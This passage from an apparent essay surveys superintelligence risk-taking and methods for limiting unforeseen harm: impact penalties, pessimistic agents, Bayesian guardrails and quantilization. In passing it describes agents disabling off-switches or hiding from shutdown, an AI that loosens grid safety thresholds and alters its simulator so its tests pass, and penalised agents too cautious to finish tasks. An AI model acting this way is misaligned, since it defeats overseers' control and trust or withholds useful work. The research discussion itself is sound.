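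Giving more weight to the distant future doesn't always make the agent more cautious either. In Jones's infinite-consumption case, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they increase, because every future generation benefits from the longer lives. This seriously weakens the hope that concern for the distant future will keep a superintelligence careful. An agent following maxipok would reject the gamble, since longer lives don't by themselves make humanity more likely to survive. But an agent that added up the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live could accept it.

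Jones acknowledges that his models leave out important considerations. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think it is much worse. They also ignore the possibility of waiting while research makes the AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of his work, adds the option of a pause. Its results, corrected in 2025 for an error in the code, show that pausing is the best choice in some cases. A patient superintelligence could also pause, and might lose very little by doing so.

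### The climber and the chalk

Making AI safer could also lead people to give it more power. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet might break a bone, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

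They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Solving the control problem might make an AI's first serious accident worse, because people would trust the AI with more. If people distrusted the AI, it might be running only one city's power grid when the accident happened. If they trusted its motives completely, it might be running every grid in the world by then.

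*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) supports the first premise by arguing that every security system eventually fails. But eventual failure is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will outpace danger "Optimism", and give three reasons to doubt it. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limit how reliable it can become. Second, safety requires more and more precision, while causing damage requires none. Third, even if safety is usually ahead of danger, a brief reversal could be disastrous.

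These are reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't show how much. A friendly superintelligence could take over much of the safety work from fallible humans. If the remaining risk were one in ten million a year, the first failure would come after ten million years on average, and people would have all the benefits of the AI until then. Cappelen and colleagues reply that any claim about net benefits is speculative, since a powerful AI could do terrible things as well as good ones. That is true, but their own claim that a later failure would be worse overall requires the same kind of estimate.

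A second group of replies is about limiting the damage from an accident. Climbers can use a net, or handles fixed to the rock that make a fall both less likely and less severe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the handles could be a great idea, but they doubt that measures to limit damage could keep up with a very powerful AI. They also accept that their argument doesn't apply above a height from which any fall is fatal, if there is one. They aren't sure there is an equivalent point for AI, since it could torture people instead of killing them. But for an AI that could already cause human extinction by accident, better safety measures would mostly delay or prevent the disaster. The argument therefore applies most clearly to the weaker systems that come before superintelligence.

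*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a laboratory should develop AI, compares development to a climb to explain why pace matters. The climber faces one danger for each day she spends high up and another for each stretch she climbs. In the model, safety research makes every later AI less dangerous, so a laboratory that waits can use the time to build protection. One reader objected in an online discussion that the paper overlooks the main safety measure some researchers want, which is to stop climbing.

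Early failures might also teach people how to prevent later ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued elsewhere that people could use an AI accident to win support for a ban on dangerous research, and that preventing small accidents might make such a ban less likely. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for such an uncertain benefit. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that a large one might come too late. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only responding to them effectively.

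It is uncertain whether people would learn enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an online analysis, concludes that perhaps no accident will ever lead to an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, claims that laboratories usually retrain a misbehaving AI without finding out exactly what went wrong. Anthropic's investigations of break-ins by its models show that a laboratory can do better, although some of the models' beliefs remained unclear.

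### Who may accept the risk

The skier mostly risks her own life, but a superintelligence would be risking everyone's. Intent alignment requires only that the AI try to do what its operator wants, so it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk to accept. An operator who is happy to take a 1% risk of extinction can't consent to it for eight billion other people.

People would also disagree about which risks were worth taking. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich, so they might accept larger gambles. In his first model, with the upper limit from the table's second row, someone with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to about 1.7% a year for 10% growth. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. At a risk of 2% a year, the poorest of the three would want the AI and the other two would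 refuse it. Age matters too. A cure for ageing might be worth a 10% risk of extinction to a woman of ninety who expects to die soon, but not to her great-granddaughter, who could wait thirty years for a safer one.

A majority vote would let some people risk the lives of others. Requiring unanimity would protect those who object, but it would let one person block a cure that billions wanted. Refusing a risk also has victims. If the superintelligence keeps its altered mosquito in the laboratory, children who never agreed to wait will die of malaria.

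Future generations can't vote, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything. If never being born is a loss, someone voting on behalf of people who might live two hundred years from now would nearly always choose to wait. A ten-year delay in ending malaria would make little difference to them, but a failure of the world's harvests could prevent them from ever being born.

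## Methods for limiting harm from error

People who disagree about how much risk a superintelligence may take can still want to reduce that risk. According to Premise 5, no known safeguard would remove it completely. Testing, action checks and staged deployment miss some problems, mostly ones nobody knows to look for. Researchers have also tried to make agents choose more cautiously, and some have proved theorems about how safe such agents would be.

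Most of this research began as work on badly specified objectives. For example, a robot might break a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. A friendly superintelligence would be more like a robot that is trying to avoid the vase but can't see it. A penalty or rule that stops the first robot may not help the second, so the test for a method here is whether it prevents harm that the agent doesn't foresee.

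### Relative reachability

Designers can't list everything that a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for closing off options. The agent earns its usual reward for the task minus β × *d*, where β sets the weight of the penalty and

*d* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0).

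Here *N* is the number of possible states of the world, *R*(*s*) is how easily the agent can now bring about state *s*, and *R*₀(*s*) is how easily it could have done so from a baseline state. The sum runs over all states, so *d* is the average loss of reachability.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of five places in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, making ten possible states. The robot can bring about all ten while the vase is whole, but only five once it is broken, so *d* is 0.5. Walking through the vase earns a reward of 1.0, and going round it earns 0.8 because it takes longer. Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With β set to 1, the direct route is worth only 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than 0.8, so the robot goes round.

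The penalty doesn't forbid irreversible actions. A robot that earns 1.0 for making an omelette and nothing otherwise will still break the eggs, because it keeps 0.5 after the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also wanted the penalty to grow with the damage. If it depended only on whether the robot could restore the room, a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking another. In an example with two vases and twenty states, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both.

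Choosing the baseline turned out to be difficult. If it is the state of the world when the robot starts, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a restaurant's conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that will break at the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot can collect its reward for the rescue and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt.

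The "stepwise" baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But some harm takes time to appear. A vase that the robot has just put on a moving belt is still whole, so the agent has to predict what would happen later if it acted and if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares, and did not claim to have a complete solution.

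### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of possible states with a list of possible goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, then

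penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|.

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing), and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could earn 10 for each if it did nothing. If an action changes these figures to 4 and 13, the penalty is 6 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20, so 0.45λ is subtracted from the agent's reward.

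Turner and colleagues penalise gains such as the one from 10 to 13 so that the agent stays open to correction. A robot that expects someone to switch it off could hide in the factory, which would greatly improve its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

The method was tested in five gridworlds. In four, the agent had to reach its goal without causing a particular side effect: jamming a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it did not observe this deduction.

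The extra goals could be random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour without anyone including "don't jam the crate". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For example, spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many plans, whichever one turns out to be right.

The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because the benefit of disabling the switch came later. Suppose the agent's only extra goal is to stay switched on, and it values each step at 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch preserves rewards worth 250. But if the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so comparing the two actions gives a penalty of only 1. The agent has to simulate what follows to calculate the full penalty.

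Turner and colleagues gave most of their other agents perfect models of the gridworld and a planning horizon of nine steps. A perfect model isolates the effect of the penalty, but it also means that these agents never faced the situation that matters most for accidents, when an agent's predictions are wrong.

### Effects missing from the agent's predictions

Suppose the robot's camera doesn't detect the vase, so its model of the room shows a clear path. The robot predicts no lost options, and its penalty is zero. The direct route is still worth 1.0, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. Neither a better list of goals nor a different baseline would help, because the robot uses the same false model of the room to calculate the penalty and to choose its path.

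A robot that is unsure whether a vase is in its way does somewhat better. If it thinks the probability is *p*, its expected penalty for going straight ahead is 0.5*p*. The longer route loses it 0.2, so it will go round only if *p* is above 40%. Setting β to 10 lowers this threshold to 4%. To make the robot avoid a vase that it thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being there, β would have to be 400,000, but a robot with that setting would also never break an egg.

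The same problem arises with the superintelligence that used a mirror bacterium to make medicine. It expected the bacterium to starve outside the laboratory, so it would have predicted that the work would close off almost no future options. The penalty would have been too small to prevent the accident.

Impact penalties can sometimes prevent unforeseen harm indirectly. A superintelligence that planned to replace the world's wheat with a new crop would foresee a large change to farming, even if it knew nothing about the danger from the pollen. A strong penalty might make it plant only a few fields. This works when an action with a large unforeseen effect also has a large foreseen one. It may not prevent harm from a vat of bacteria, which has no large foreseen effect.

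### Impact measures since 2025

Impact penalties have been hard to use outside gridworlds. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which it can't fully do in an open-ended setting. Some researchers have kept parts of the older methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, so it loses the protection against an agent making itself harder to switch off.

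*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the *Q*ᵢ with scores from overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The overseers don't need to agree on what would be best.

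Their method also adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works. After each action, the new weight is

λ + η × (loss − α),

where η is the size of the adjustment, the loss is between 0 and 1, and α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate. If α is 1%, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.99η, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01η. One failure therefore makes the agent more cautious for the next 99 steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary picks the situations.

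In tests, the actual rates of harm closely matched the targets. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. The method also greatly reduced unethical behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games.

Unlike the older penalties, this one can respond to harm that neither the agent nor its overseers foresaw, because its weight rises after any recorded loss. But the loss has to happen first, and somebody has to record it. The method suits an agent that occasionally writes faulty code, but it gives no protection against a mistake that nobody survives, and an average of one catastrophe per hundred actions would be too high.

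The theorem also holds only if a sufficiently cautious agent is safe, so the agent's fallback must be harmless. Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for a robot in a room with a vase, but an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators would kill the patients by doing nothing.

Breaking a vase is also far less harmful than a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for measuring the difference. The upper mark is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below that counts as harm. The lower mark is the value of a future unrelated to what people want, in which everything they have built up is gone. If the two marks are 100 and 0, breaking a vase might leave the world at 99.9999 and destroying most of its harvests might leave it at 20. Placing an outcome on this scale requires someone to judge its value,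 which the use of random extra goals was meant to avoid.

Another approach is to correct the agent's predictions directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses recent arguments that a software tool's interface should describe the tool's effects to the agent. An agent that knows a command deletes files permanently can take more care with it. But this helps only with effects the toolmaker knows about. The agent also has to recognise when it lacks information. On tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained agents learned to ask.

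### Acting on the worst plausible theory

The robot that can't see the vase would do better if it took seriously the possibility that its picture of the room was wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that does this all the time. It has many world-models and gives each a share of its belief, which it updates as it learns. At every step it proceeds as follows:

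1. It takes its most probable world-models, in order, until they cover more than a fixed share of its belief, called β. (This β has nothing to do with the weight in relative reachability.)
2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan.
3. It finds the plan with the best worst case.
4. It estimates how well a trusted mentor would do in its place. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor act.

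The mentor could be a person or an existing system that people know to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls towards zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause any given event of this kind, as long as the event is within certain limits of complexity. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even be able to recognise it as a disaster. If the mentor never causes it either, it probably won't happen at all.

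The proof uses a copy of the true world-model, altered so that reward is zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the altered copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or turns to its mentor.

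In this way the theorem covers harm that the agent doesn't expect, because the method treats novelty itself as a danger. The superintelligence with the mirror bacterium would have to take seriously the possibility that releasing it would be catastrophic, however confident it was that the bacterium would starve.

The protection may require extreme pessimism. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) ÷ *w*, where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the doomed copy. If *w* is one in a million, keeping that chance to one in a thousand means 1 − β can be at most one in a billion. The agent would have to plan for the worst of the models that together hold all but a billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first. As the evidence raised the agent's belief in the true model, its belief in the doomed copy would rise in proportion,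 and the same limit would require less pessimism.

The protection the theorem offers also depends on what the mentor would do. People working without a superintelligence would be unlikely to accidentally cause a disaster that required a thousand precise steps, but some disasters require far fewer. If the designers of Castle Bravo had been the mentors, the agent could have left the first test of a bomb containing lithium-7 to them, and they would have gone ahead.

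### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explore a similar way to check another AI's actions in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the checker to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, it may outvote the one who is right. If it uses the highest estimate of risk from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. The committee can also ignore members whose theories have become too implausible.

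Suppose a superintelligence wants to use the mirror bacterium to make medicine, and the checker blocks any action with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The checker has three theories.

| Theory | Share of belief | Chance of catastrophe if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium starves at once outside the laboratory | 70% | 0.001% |
| It survives for a few days | 29.9% | 0.01% |
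| It can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form | 0.1% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by belief, is about 0.05%, so a checker that used the average would allow the work. Bengio and colleagues' rule instead uses the highest risk estimate from any theory that is plausible enough. A theory is plausible enough if it has at least a fraction α of the combined belief in itself and all more probable theories. If α is 1%, the third theory is excluded and the checker allows the work. If α is just under 0.05%, the third theory is included, the estimated risk is 50%, and the checker blocks the work.

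Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the probability the checker initially gave the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ their estimate will never fall below the true risk. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05. If the checker initially gave the true theory a probability of 1%, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require choosing α. It applies when observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. After enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and they call the assumption of independence unrealistic.

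Bengio's later work proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that such a system could act as a guardrail for a more active AI by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and rejecting the risky ones. A second Scientist AI could check the first when the stakes are high, though a copy of the first would probably share many of its false beliefs.

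The paper also points out that the guardrail cannot estimate the risk from an event to which it assigns zero probability. To estimate the risk if the bacterium escaped, it would divide the probability of an escape followed by a catastrophe by the probability of an escape. If both were zero, the result would be undefined. The paper recommends caution in such cases. A guardrail that returned no estimate would be safer here than one that returned a low number with no basis.

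### When the true theory is missing

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and Bengio and colleagues' bounds both rely on the assumption that the true world-model is among those the system considers. If it is not, the worst case the system considers may be much better than what actually happens.

If a cautious agent had a thousand theories of the Castle Bravo bomb that all treated lithium-7 as inert and predicted yields between 4 and 8 megatons, it would have expected at most 8 megatons, however pessimistically it weighed them. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

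But if even one theory had allowed lithium-7 to split, the earlier test in 1952 could not have made it less credible relative to its rivals, because that bomb contained no lithium-7. Averaging the theories' predictions might have hidden the danger, but designers following a cautious enough rule would have kept the theory and seen the danger. These methods are therefore useful against a danger that somebody has thought of and others have dismissed too easily.

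To avoid leaving out the true model of the world, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could consider every world-model that a computer program could express. This set would contain the true model unless no program could capture the world's behaviour. But nobody could run such an agent, and Cohen and Hutter say their method is tractable only with very simple sets of models. Builders would have to choose a smaller set, which might not contain the true model.

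Practical versions of Bengio and colleagues' method would use a neural network to estimate the bound, since calculating it exactly is also infeasible. The network would make errors, and an agent that searched hard for plans the guardrail would approve might find ones it had wrongly judged safe, so the optimizer's curse would apply to the guardrail's errors as well as the agent's. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include how to correct for such errors and whether the guardrail could use partial explanations, such as an account of one thing that might go wrong, instead of a complete theory of the world.

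Unrecorded harm is another problem. One theory may predict when harm will occur, while a rival predicts only when the records will show it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the records then miss some harm, the rival fits the evidence better. In the case of the childhood vaccine that causes infertility, a checker could become very good at predicting the first fifteen years of medical records without learning to predict the infertility. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could treat deliberate tampering with the records as a harm in itself. An innocent gap is harder to deal with, because nobody may know it is there.

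### Choosing a good enough plan

Pessimism improves how the agent acts on its beliefs, whereas quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, relies much less on those beliefs. It starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as plans that human experts would propose, and how often they would propose each one. The agent ranks the plans by how well it expects them to turn out and keeps the top fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by how often the experts would propose it.

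This limits how much the agent can favour any plan. Discarding everything below the top fraction *q* makes each remaining plan 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with, and no plan can gain more than that. So if *p*(*a*) is the original probability of plan *a* and *h*(*a*) is the harm it would do,

expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

The sum on the right is the expected harm from picking an ordinary plan. If the chance of catastrophe from an ordinary plan is one in a million and *q* is 0.001, the chance of catastrophe from the agent's choice is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds even if the agent ranks every catastrophic plan at the top. It doesn't depend on the agent foreseeing the harm or on anyone including the true world-model in a list.

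*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the analogy of a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who takes an apple at random will probably be fine, but someone who searches for the best-looking one could end up with the rotten apple if whatever made it rot also made it shine.

Quantilization also weakens the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 plans had a fatal flaw that raised their scores, and one of those ten scored highest in about 15% of searches. An agent that picked at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans would choose a flawed one only about 4% of the time. Under the bound, this figure can't exceed 10%, however much the flaw raises the scores.

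The weak point is the collection of ordinary plans. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted collection would come from. Human plans may be less safe than they look, since people were working on parts of mirror life before anyone published a warning. A good safety record is weak evidence about such rare disasters unless it covers millions of plans. Even then, a plan that was safe when people carried it out slowly and stopped when something seemed wrong might not be safe when an AI carries it out in an afternoon.

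The bound also weakens quickly over a series of choices. If *q* is 0.5, each choice at most doubles the probability of an action, but ten choices in a row could make a particular harmful sequence 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. If *q* is 0.001, two choices could make it a million times as likely. If the original risk over both steps was one in a million, the bound would allow catastrophe to become certain. The agent could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but it would be less able to respond to surprises.

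### Too much capability, or too little knowledge

A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to limit an AI's capability. It concerns an AI that judges its actions only by their outcomes and pursues an imperfect version of what its designer wants. In the model, random behaviour is safe, much as an untrained robot would just fall over, but a sufficiently capable AI with almost any such objective causes a catastrophe.

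The designer could prevent this by specifying the objective well enough, but that would take an impractical amount of information. The designer has to describe more than one safe outcome, because the AI may be unable to bring about a particular one. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They argue that letting the AI generalise from one outcome to similar ones is unlikely to solve the problem.

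They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. With even a tiny amount of information about what the designer wants, there is some objective and some level of capability at which the AI does better than having no useful AI. The proof keeps the AI's choices close to a random selection of harmless policies, which resembles quantilization. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level of capability, and the improvement may be small.

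In this model, the AI knows exactly how the world works but pursues the wrong objective, so the catastrophe it causes is not an accident. In the energy example, it loosens the safety thresholds because protective shutdowns count as outages, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The theorem does not show that a superintelligence with the right objective would cause a catastrophe by mistake.

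Limiting an AI's capability may conflict with preventing mistakes. Marklund and colleagues describe two practical ways to limit it: keeping the AI close to an earlier version of itself and stopping its training early. They interpret both as limiting how much the AI learns about its environment. Ignorance makes an AI with the wrong goal less dangerous, but a well-meaning one needs to know about the weak transmission line or the serial number on the boiler to avoid an accident. A designer who wasn't sure that the AI's goals were right would have to choose which danger to reduce.

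Keeping an AI's plans close to ordinary human ones avoids part of this conflict, because it limits what the AI does but not what it may learn. The AI can read every maintenance record, but it must still choose a plan that people might have proposed.

### What caution costs

Attainable utility preservation can make an agent too cautious to do anything useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent can no longer pursue the extra goals. The scaled penalty for this is 1, which is multiplied by a weight, λ, so finishing the task is worth 1 − λ. At their usual setting of λ = 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, finishing would lose it points, so it never finishes.

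Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This would be sensible for a factory robot, whose first useful action is unlikely to be a disaster. But a superintelligence could be badly wrong about the first action it finds attractive enough to take despite the penalty.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents working for different teams. The agents could do one another favours, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those who asked for help fell by the same seven percentage points. The paper also tested an automatic check that reported the later effects of the agents' code. The results suggest that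 this feedback, unlike the penalty, can help agents keep granting favours but more safely. It can also reveal harm that an agent hadn't predicted, which is useful if there is still time to repair it.

Bengio and colleagues used an imaginary slot machine to measure how much their guardrails reduce an agent's performance. The machine has ten levers, and the agent learns from experience which ones pay best. But the machine explodes if a single payment is too high, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

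When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely blew up the machine but earned very little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few pulls, and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, and neither was consistently better. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted pulls with a risk of up to 10%. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%.

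Researchers can't yet say how much a cautious guardrail might exaggerate harm. Some simple theories will fit all the evidence and still predict disaster from a harmless action. If the guardrail has to allow for every such theory, it may be as likely to block a new malaria treatment as a mirror bacterium.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar weakness, because its safety theorem applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first disaster of some kind would also avoid causing the first cure of comparable complexity, unless its mentor did it. People who wanted a superintelligence to do something new would therefore mostly have to do it themselves, and the agent would hand over to its mentor less often over time. The agent can still improve on its mentor at familiar tasks. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward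 of 1 and a reward of a half, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

The benefit lost through quantilization is easier to calculate. In the earlier search through a million plans, where error made up half of the variance in the estimates, the best-looking plan was worth about 3.4 on average. An agent that picked at random from the top thousandth of plans would get one worth about 2.4. It would give up less than a third of the benefit in return for a limit on the harm, a trade many people would consider good.

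The calculation assumes that the best plans are already in the collection. People want a superintelligence because it might think of plans that no expert would propose, but the agent has no chance of choosing those. If such plans are worth ten times as much as anything in the collection, the agent gives up far more than a third. It would then be much like Conitzer's humans, who could lead infected ants away from the colony but were not allowed to use an antifungal.

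Shah and colleagues don't expect the benefits of limiting optimisation to outweigh the drawbacks, because the limits restrict all of an agent's planning, including the safe parts. The researchers are more positive about training an AI with a short planning horizon and having people approve its steps. This can stop the AI from learning long schemes to cheat its reward, and it needn't make the AI worse at short tasks. But someone still has to foresee the distant effects of each step. People would approve the childhood vaccine, for example, if they believed it was harmless.

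Developers could apply these methods more strictly to some tasks than to others. A superintelligence that translated books could work with hardly any restrictions, while one that designed organisms could be limited to familiar techniques and required to ask before trying anything new. Developers would have to know which tasks were dangerous, and this can be hard to predict. The chemists who developed CFCs to make refrigerators safer did not know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.
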